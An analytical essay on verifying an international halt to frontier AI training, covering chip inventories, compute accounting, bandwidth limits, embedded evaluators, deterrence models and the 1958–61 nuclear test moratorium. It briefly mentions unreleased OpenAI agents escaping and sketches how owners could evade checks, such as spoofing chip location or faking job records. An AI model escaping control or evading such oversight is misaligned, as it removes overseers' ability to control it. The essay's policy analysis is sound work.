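In the simplest inspection, the owner declares its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors visit to count the chips and install security cameras to check that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could do this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and a training run can be spread across many small sites.

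New chips could also report where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometers of the server. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

Inspectors can use an accurate inventory to calculate the largest training run the declared chips could complete in a given time. The inventory doesn't show what the chips are doing, and a camera pointed at a rack of servers would record the same picture before and after a halt.

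### Checking what the chips compute

The six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are:

- security features built into the chips, which can log what they run;
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence services.

The first three let inspectors compare what an owner declares with what its chips do. One use is compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of every job. Inspectors check it and work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

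A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time, the unexplained 5% allows about 5 × 10^24 operations a month. At that rate, a secret run of 10^26 would take 20 months, but one the size of DeepSeek's V3 would fit into a month. Combining the unexplained time at ten such sites would shorten the larger run to two months.

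The owner could also invent jobs to cover the missing time. To catch this, inspectors could pick registered jobs at random, run them again and compare the results. If 5% of the entries are false, re-running 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and re-running 60 gives a 95% chance. But the inspectors would need the developer's code and data, so both governments would have to trust the computers that did the re-running.

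A cruder method limits the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. At one megabyte a second, the slow link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, enough for the chips to keep serving customers. To join a large training run, the group would have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would take more than two days, and a normal run needs thousands. Compressing the updates or exchanging them less often would weaken the limit.

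Bandwidth limits need only minor changes to existing technology, but most of these methods need years of development. Until then, a determined state could probably get around all three hardware layers. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't verify rules about data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed that developers can spread training over small sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly, so their estimate may be cautious. Five years is still a long time if AI is already speeding up AI research.

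### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware, and they can expose an undeclared site, which a sensor in a declared data center can't do. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they depend on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher's model is the US markets regulator's whistleblower program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but this would do little for a researcher who feared that government. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq in January 2003, when the people they wanted to interview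 privately insisted on having an Iraqi official present.

Chemical weapons inspectors already have a treaty right to interview staff. The same treaty lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, although no government has ever demanded one.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Can it show that large runs have stopped? | Can it show that research has stopped? |
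|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory, inspectors, cameras | Chips missing from or added to declared sites | Ready if owners grant access | No, but it limits their size | No |
| Compute accounting | Chip time that the owner's register doesn't explain | Years away | Yes, at declared sites | Hardly; small experiments fit in the margin of error |
| Bandwidth limits | Chips with faster outside links than the rules allow | Fairly close | Mostly, at declared sites | No |
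| Evaluators inside a developer | Plans, internal models, the pace of research | In use at Anthropic | Yes, at that developer | Probably, at that developer |
| Protected interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know, including secret sites | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Only if people talk | Only if people talk |

### Why research is harder to inspect than training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and much capabilities research needs far less. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had found about half of these methods using less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s fit in one server and could perform that many operations in about four days. In the accounting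 example above, the unexplained 5% of the site equals 5,000 chips, or 625 such servers. The group of 128 chips behind a slow link could run an experiment of that size in under six hours.

Scher thinks checking may still be possible. Some of the most important methods bring different gains at large scale, and many ideas that work in small experiments later fail, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher informally guesses that if governments made the research a crime, effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

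The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms. For declared organizations, Scher favors automated checks, such as an AI system that reads all the code and reports only possible violations. The inspectors would have to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Another promising check is to review the training code on large declared clusters for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. A secret laboratory might discover a method on a few hidden servers, but it would want a large cluster to use the method, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The check fails if the laboratory has its own large hidden cluster.

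Secret data centers are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis, and automation makes the problem worse, because interviews and whistleblowers become less useful when AI models do most of the work. But inspectors could monitor AI workers on declared chips much more closely than they could legally monitor people.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that Scher's paper builds on, combines limits on the size of training runs with a ban on dangerous research. Inspectors could plausibly enforce the training limits on chips they know about. The research ban would depend much more on fear of punishment and on people reporting violations.

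### Moving the chips to inspected sites

Plan A would make the inspectors' job easier by moving nearly all AI chips to the jointly audited sites mentioned earlier, which *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) calls "whitesites".

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules that would require chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centers that house the chips to register and submit to inspection. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would have to be open about their work. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either the US or the Chinese government halt them at any time.

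Under such rules, an inspector who found a large group of AI chips in an unregistered building wouldn't have to work out what they were computing, because their location would already be a violation. That avoids the hardest part of inspection, though only for chips that someone finds. Inside the whitesites, inspectors would still need methods that are not ready. The plan allows one to two years to develop them, which is optimistic compared with the five years Harack and colleagues assume.

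The halt switch is also risky. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each use. Under Plan A, either government could use the switch alone. A cloud company might accept this as a condition of operating, but I don't think a military would run its missile defense on chips that its main rival could switch off. It would ask for an exemption, and the other side would then have to worry about what the exempt chips were doing.

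### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei's November proposal for US legislation doesn't depend on new hardware, and its five principles include one on testing and auditing and another on embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and others depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument fits the escape of OpenAI's unreleased agents in July.

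Anthropic gives six METR researchers such access, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models.

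Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training details among the information the company can show evaluators but not the public. An observer would need this information to verify a halt. Evaluators could look for a training run in the company's job logs, or read the plans it made before announcing a delay. They could also confirm that Anthropic was keeping to its 14-day wait.

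Their view of research would be less precise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement had been 1.3 or 3 times the historical one. Evaluators with that access would probably notice if capabilities research stopped, but they might miss a cut of a third. The team was also equivalent to only about two and a half full-time people.

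Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, while METR is a nonprofit without legal powers. The Decoder reports that an earlier framework from Anthropic would add some of those powers. Developers would send a government agency a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The agency could block risky models, and companies would face penalties for lying, so an American regulator would have good reason to trust what it learned.

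A foreign government would have less reason than a domestic regulator to trust evaluators who confirm a company's halt. Suppose evaluators confirm a real halt 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 5% of the time. Their confirmation would raise a domestic regulator's confidence that the halt is real from 50% to 95%. Beijing might think there is an even chance that Washington controls what the evaluators publish and would have them confirm any claimed halt, real or not. The same report would then raise Beijing's confidence only from 50% to 65%. Washington would presumably discount a Chinese evaluator's report on DeepSeek in the same way.

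Scher's version of embedded evaluators would be more convincing abroad because the auditors would come from an international authority. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. But an auditor whom Beijing trusted would see the training methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report to avoid helping competitors. In the meantime, the think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

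### What access costs a company and a military

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting side without revealing too much about the other. The problem is worst where spying from a distance isn't enough and forbidden work happens in the same buildings as permitted work.

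Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features of a technology that affect this tradeoff. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its civilian and military uses apart, and integration is how deeply it is built into other activities. Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and they see many unrelated secrets in the process if integration is high. Daley cites their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology, and the same two features apply to data centers.

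| Site | How an inspector could recognize forbidden work | What else the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | By looking, often from space | Little |
| Biotechnology plant | With difficulty, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons | Valuable commercial processes |
| Commercial data center | By checking what the chips run | Training methods, customers' data, spare capacity |
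| Military data center | By checking what the chips run | Intelligence targets, war plans, weak points in wartime computing |

Company and state data centers can use identical chips, so it is hard to tell civilian from military use in either. They differ mainly in what the computing is integrated with. A company's losses from inspection would be mostly commercial, and confidentiality agreements, fines and other payments can make up for some of them. No payment would make up for a rival learning which of its own submarines a military could track. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

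Commercial sites may not stay easy to inspect. Once a cloud company runs secret military work alongside its ordinary business, letting foreign inspectors into the building exposes both. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. A government could put its classified work in separate buildings and let inspectors count the chips going in without seeing what the chips are used for. In a building with 10,000 H100s, a secret run of 10^26 operations would take about ten months. But those chips could also make up 1,250 eight-chip servers, each enough for much capabilities research, so counting chips would limit large runs far better than it would limit research.

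Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily make the tradeoff easier. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Daley argues that AI strengthens both detection and this kind of inference. The inspected state may respond by restricting the data, which increases doubt and leads the inspecting state to ask for more access.

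### Checking without seeing the secrets

Privacy-preserving computation is an attempt to avoid this tradeoff. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without showing it the data. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

For rival governments, Harack proposes a more secure version that uses a neutral data center overseen by both sides. While the inspected party's chips run, trusted hardware records cryptographic commitments, a kind of fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. Later, the inspected party brings the original data to the neutral site. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results, such as whether a run exceeded a limit. The inspecting side can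 also keep its test questions secret so that nobody can train a model just to pass them.

Inspection could help companies soon. Chips such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell already support confidential computing, the commercial form of the technology, and Harack thinks it is probably good enough for models of low to medium sensitivity. He wouldn't rely on it for state secrets, because it wasn't built to withstand attacks by the United States or China. A military might also refuse to bring its data to a building that its rival helped design.

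Even a perfect system would reveal some information through a yes-or-no answer repeated every week. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that work did not test a whole inspection system against a hostile state. The method also works only on chips that carry the recording hardware, so a covert project with its own undeclared chips would produce no fingerprints to check.

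## Restraint between an open rival and a secretive one

Most methods for verifying a halt in AI development are years from being ready. Until then, two rivals who agreed to hold back would have to monitor each other mainly from outside, and one of them might be much easier to observe. Their restraint could still last if neither expected to gain by cheating.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government has agreed to stop its large training runs and is thinking of continuing in secret. If nobody notices, it gains G, such as a lead in military technology. If its rival notices, it loses L, because the rival resumes its own runs, cuts off trade or does something worse. Keeping the promise brings neither. With a detection probability of d, the average result of cheating is

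(1 − d) × G − d × L,

which is zero or less when d is at least G / (G + L).

If the gain G and the penalty L are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so fear of discovery deters a government with a d of 0.9 but not one with a d of 0.3. If L is three times G, the threshold falls to 0.25, and both governments have reason to comply. The harder a government is to observe, the larger the penalty has to be. At a d of 0.9, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain is enough. At a d of 0.13, the rough figure for past secret state programs, the penalty has to be almost seven times the gain.

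If a secret project delivers its gain in six months, the chance of detecting it in time is lower than the yearly chance. It falls from 0.9 to about 0.68 for the open rival and from 0.3 to about 0.16 for the secretive government, and a penalty of three times the gain no longer deters the secretive government.

Two governments that were both terrified of advanced AI could still have a reason to cheat, because G is the gain from going a little past the agreed limit. Their fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but going slightly past it could still look both safe and useful. The model leaves out that governments sometimes keep agreements they could profitably break, to protect their reputation or because they think it right.

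### How restraint can fail when nobody cheats

False alarms weaken deterrence. A government that risks the penalty even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If it faces that risk with probability f, the threshold becomes

d ≥ (G + f × L) / (G + L).

| Penalty L | Threshold for d with no false alarms | Threshold for d with f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to G | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 times G | 0.25 | 0.40 |
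| 10 times G | 0.09 | 0.27 |

When f is 0.2, a threefold penalty no longer deters a government whose d is 0.3, and a tenfold penalty barely does. If d were no higher than f, no penalty would deter it, because complying would be at least as risky as cheating.

Green and Porter found a more discouraging result in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They modeled a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high by limiting how much each one sells. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price could mean that a member has cheated or just that customers are buying less. The firms' rule is to return to ordinary competition for a fixed time whenever the price drops below a certain level, then resume cooperating.

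If the firms choose well which price triggers a price war and how long the war lasts, no member gains by cheating, so everyone knows that a low price came from weak demand. They still have to start the price war, because cheating would pay if they forgave low prices. Cooperation therefore breaks down from time to time even though no one cheats.

Two honest governments watching each other would have the same problem. If each had an independent 20% chance per year of setting off a false alarm, they would have only an 11% chance of getting through five years without one. At 5% each, the chance would be 60%. Ignoring weaker signs would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower d.

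The governments would be worse off than the firms in two ways. Firms all see the same price, so they know when a price war has begun and when it should end. Washington and Beijing would each have secret evidence, and one might restart training without the other understanding why. Firms can also return to the old price afterward, whereas a model trained during a three-month breakdown would still exist when the halt resumed.

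### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without inspections. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides meeting in Geneva concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Nobody built the network. On August 22, President Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

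All three countries hurried to finish tests before the talks opened on October 31, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterward. Eisenhower (1958) protested on November 7 in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* but left the American suspension in place.

The moratorium formally expired at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but promised to announce any new tests first. From then on, restraint depended on separate public statements, with no treaty and no agreed definition of a test. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American negotiator that "it all depends on what you mean by testing". In August 1961 President Kennedy approved laboratory explosions with yields of up to one ton of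 TNT, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Los Alamos had been secretly conducting much smaller ones since 1960.

In July 1961, a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported that American officials could not tell whether the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons underground (State Department, *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*). Analysts had noticed some suspicious activity, but it could be explained equally well without testing. The panel thought that the United States would keep some of its lead if neither country tested, but that extensive secret testing could put the Soviet Union ahead in as little as three to four years. It knew of no American test so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical.

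Kennedy was already leaning toward testing. On August 8 he told the National Security Council that the United States should resume "fairly soon". Harold Brown, who then ran the Pentagon's research and later became defense secretary, wrote that his department wanted underground tests as soon as they were "politically expedient".

Both governments seem to have expected the United States to resume nuclear testing first. An American intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (January 1961), assumed it would and judged that the Soviet Union would follow in time. According to the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), Soviet leaders probably thought the same in the spring and hoped the Americans would take the blame.

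Instead, the Soviet Union announced on August 30 that it would resume testing, and began on September 1. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence knew of the announcement beforehand, but apparently only in time for the White House to start drafting a reply. A week after the first test, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume, partly to work on missile defense and partly to put pressure on the West over Berlin. Workers had been preparing the test sites for many months.

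The Soviet Union announced its nuclear tests before it carried them out, and the official list that Russia published in 1996 has none between November 1958 and September 1961. It prepared for them in secret, but the moratorium never prohibited preparation, so "cheating" is not quite the right word. A halt to large training runs would have the same weakness if it allowed research and construction to continue.

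### Kennedy's argument about open societies

On March 2, 1962, Kennedy announced that the United States would resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty with inspections. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he explained that his administration had studied whether it could accept another moratorium while keeping its own tests ready in case the other side broke it, and had found this impossible. In "a society of free choice", he said, the best scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break its word. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

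There was some truth to this. The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities after 1958, and for more than six months starting in June 1960, its Nevada site had no budget for staying ready to test weapons. The Soviet government could order its scientists to prepare for tests and could keep the press from finding out.

But Kennedy was also defending a decision he had already made. The United States had tested underground in mid-September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, so it had kept some ability to respond. The longer wait for atmospheric tests was partly his own choice. He conceded that the Soviet tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but he feared what another series might do if the West stood still.

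Later events weaken Kennedy's claim further. In 1963 the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. One of the American military's conditions for supporting it was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, which it did for years. Its scientists did not drift away, because underground testing kept them busy. An AI company could probably stay ready in the same way under a partial halt. If it stopped only its largest runs, its researchers could work on smaller experiments and it could use its chips to serve customers. Kennedy's argument applies much better to a complete halt in capabilities research, which would leave the company's best people with little reason to stay.

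The 1963 treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside, and neither superpower has tested in the atmosphere since. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, had insisted on an international organization with the power to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. American negotiators first asked for about 20 visits a year and later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating. Khrushchev suggested two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is how the conflict between transparency and security looked from the secretive side. American officials had also made a deal harder by setting d too low, because they relied on new data that exaggerated how hard it was to tell an underground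 test from an earthquake.

### Does openness put a country at a disadvantage?

If G and L are equal, an open country with a d of 0.9 has to comply, while a secretive one with a d of 0.3 can gain by cheating. The open country can work this out, so it may refuse to stop at all. If it does stop, it may lose researchers to other work, as Kennedy feared, and its press and investors will notice every exception it makes for itself.

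However, a country's openness can also make its rival less likely to cheat. A secretive government may want a covert project partly as insurance, in case the open country is cheating. If it can see that the open country has stopped, it needs less insurance. Suppose insurance accounts for 60% of G. Without it, G falls from L to 0.4L, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.29, just below the secretive government's d of 0.3.

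I find this only half convincing, because a rival that can see the open country has stopped advancing also knows that a lead would be easier to win. A government that mainly feared falling behind would feel safer, but one that wanted to dominate would see an opportunity.

An open country's ability to resume can also deter cheating, as long as its rival can see it. If American companies kept their chips running and their staff employed, Beijing would know that they could restart training within weeks of discovering a covert project. That would raise L. Maintaining this ability is cheaper for AI than it was for nuclear tests, since revenue from customers pays for the chips. But readiness to resume looks a lot like preparation to break the agreement, as it did at the Soviet test sites in 1961.

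The open country may also be less open than its leaders think. If its companies do classified work, a year without news from them is much weaker evidence that they have stopped. A secretive government may assume that others hide as much as it does, as Soviet officials did while their own secret bioweapons program, Biopreparat, was growing.

### Whether democracies make more credible promises

For decades, political scientists have studied the related question of whether democracies make more credible threats. James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who backs down from a public threat suffers politically at home, probably more so in a democracy, so other governments should take a democracy's threats more seriously. Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that many authoritarian leaders face a similar risk, because party or military elites can remove them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reexamined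 past crises in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) and found that democracies' threats had been no more successful than other countries'.

A halt is a promise, and the evidence on whether states keep promises comes mostly from alliances. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less reliable allies in war. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in 2009 that authoritarian states became more likely to break alliances when a new leader relied on different supporters, while democracies did not. This research gives neither Washington nor Beijing much reason to think its promises are more reliable than the other's.

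It also deals mostly with actions everyone can see. Voters can't punish a president for a project they have never heard of. An elected government can also leave an agreement openly. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Chinese leaders might reasonably worry more about the next American election than about a secret American data center.

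Documents from 1961 suggest that public opinion restrained the United States only slightly more than the Soviet Union. The January estimate predicted severe criticism abroad if the Americans resumed testing, but the Joint Staff's intelligence director refused to endorse it, partly because he thought it exaggerated the importance of "world opinion". By September, analysts suspected that Soviet leaders were counting on frightened neutral countries to press Washington for concessions, because Washington was more sensitive to popular feeling than Moscow.

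### Companies, states and mixed pairs

| Pair | How well they can see each other | What cheating might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies in one country | Fairly well in both directions | Fines, lawsuits, lost staff |
| Two state programs | Poorly in both directions | A renewed race, sanctions, sabotage |
| A company-led country and a state-led one | Well in one direction only | The same, plus domestic penalties for the companies |

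Restraint between two companies is most likely to last if a government backs it. If breaking a halt would earn a company $1 billion and d is 0.9, a fine of about $111 million would deter it. The $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 would be too small, but a European fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue would be large enough. Without a government, a company could do little to punish a competitor except resume its own training, and competition law makes even agreeing to a halt risky.

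Two state programs would at least face the same problem. If each had a d of 0.3, each would need to threaten a penalty of more than twice the gain, and a year without detected violations would do little to reassure either. Both could order their scientists to stay ready. Neither would feel uniquely exposed, but both would have good reason to keep a covert project as insurance.

If companies lead AI development in one country and the state leads it in the other, a year with no sign of a violation would reassure the state-led country far more than the company-led one. The company-led country would also have to bind several competing companies before it could promise anything, probably through a public law that took months to pass. The state-led country could order a halt within a day and secretly reverse it the next. To offset these disadvantages, the company-led country could ask for more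 inspections than it accepted, demand a larger penalty for violations, or limit the agreement to activities it could observe from outside, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did. An AI agreement limited in this way would cover large new data centers but leave out most research.

### Threatening sabotage

States can also try to deter a covert race by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and believe the major powers are already in this position. The possible steps escalate from spying to covert tampering with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes and wider war.

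They argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities it would ban and each side would fear the other's secret work, whereas sabotage would not require a treaty. They doubt that a state could protect itself from sabotage by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could still use hackers and insiders.

Washington think tanks have since taken up a version of the idea. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security on what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes considers both strikes on data centers and cyberattacks, and thinks the cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

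MAIM raises L but still depends on d, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. A sabotage attempt may also fail. If a rival had a 30% chance of finding a covert project and a 50% chance of then disabling it, the combined chance would be 15%, and the penalty would have to be nearly six times the gain. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would have to judge a rival's progress from indirect signs such as chips and data centers, and could either miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

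MAIM might also restrain the open country more than the secretive one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. That may be true of a company whose staff discuss their work on Slack, but a military laboratory can keep its work on isolated networks. They also expect that satellites would easily spot a huge government project in the desert, but a covert project could avoid one big site.

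The comparison with nuclear deterrence has other problems. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that would be unmistakable, whereas MAIM requires a state to act first, on uncertain evidence, against a project that may never succeed. Covert sabotage also deters nobody unless the victim knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. For the same reason, a developer whose run failed by accident might blame a rival and retaliate.

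"Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects works better with more information about them. It recommends that governments agree beforehand on what each kind of attack would mean, build data centers away from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. States could then avoid attacking data centers that merely serve customers. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as the paper calls this form of deterrence, therefore needs much of the same verification as a treaty, and differs mainly in how a state would persuade its rival to accept that verification.

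### What Washington and Beijing were saying

In the autumn of 2026, neither government was offering to stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but also to stay ahead. Even Amodei, who was asking for a slowdown, told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too.

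Qi (2026) reports these statements and Chinese experts' reactions to them in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, said Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others. He called for coordination between the major economies, but neither he nor the foreign ministry proposed a limit that China would accept.

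Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. When the gap is that small, a few months of secret training could change which country leads, so cheating is tempting and G is large for both countries.

Before the two presidents met that September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that AI safety needed time most and that the two governments could help create it. The incident hotline the governments set up afterward could at least lower f if officials used it to ask about a suspicious sign before acting on it.
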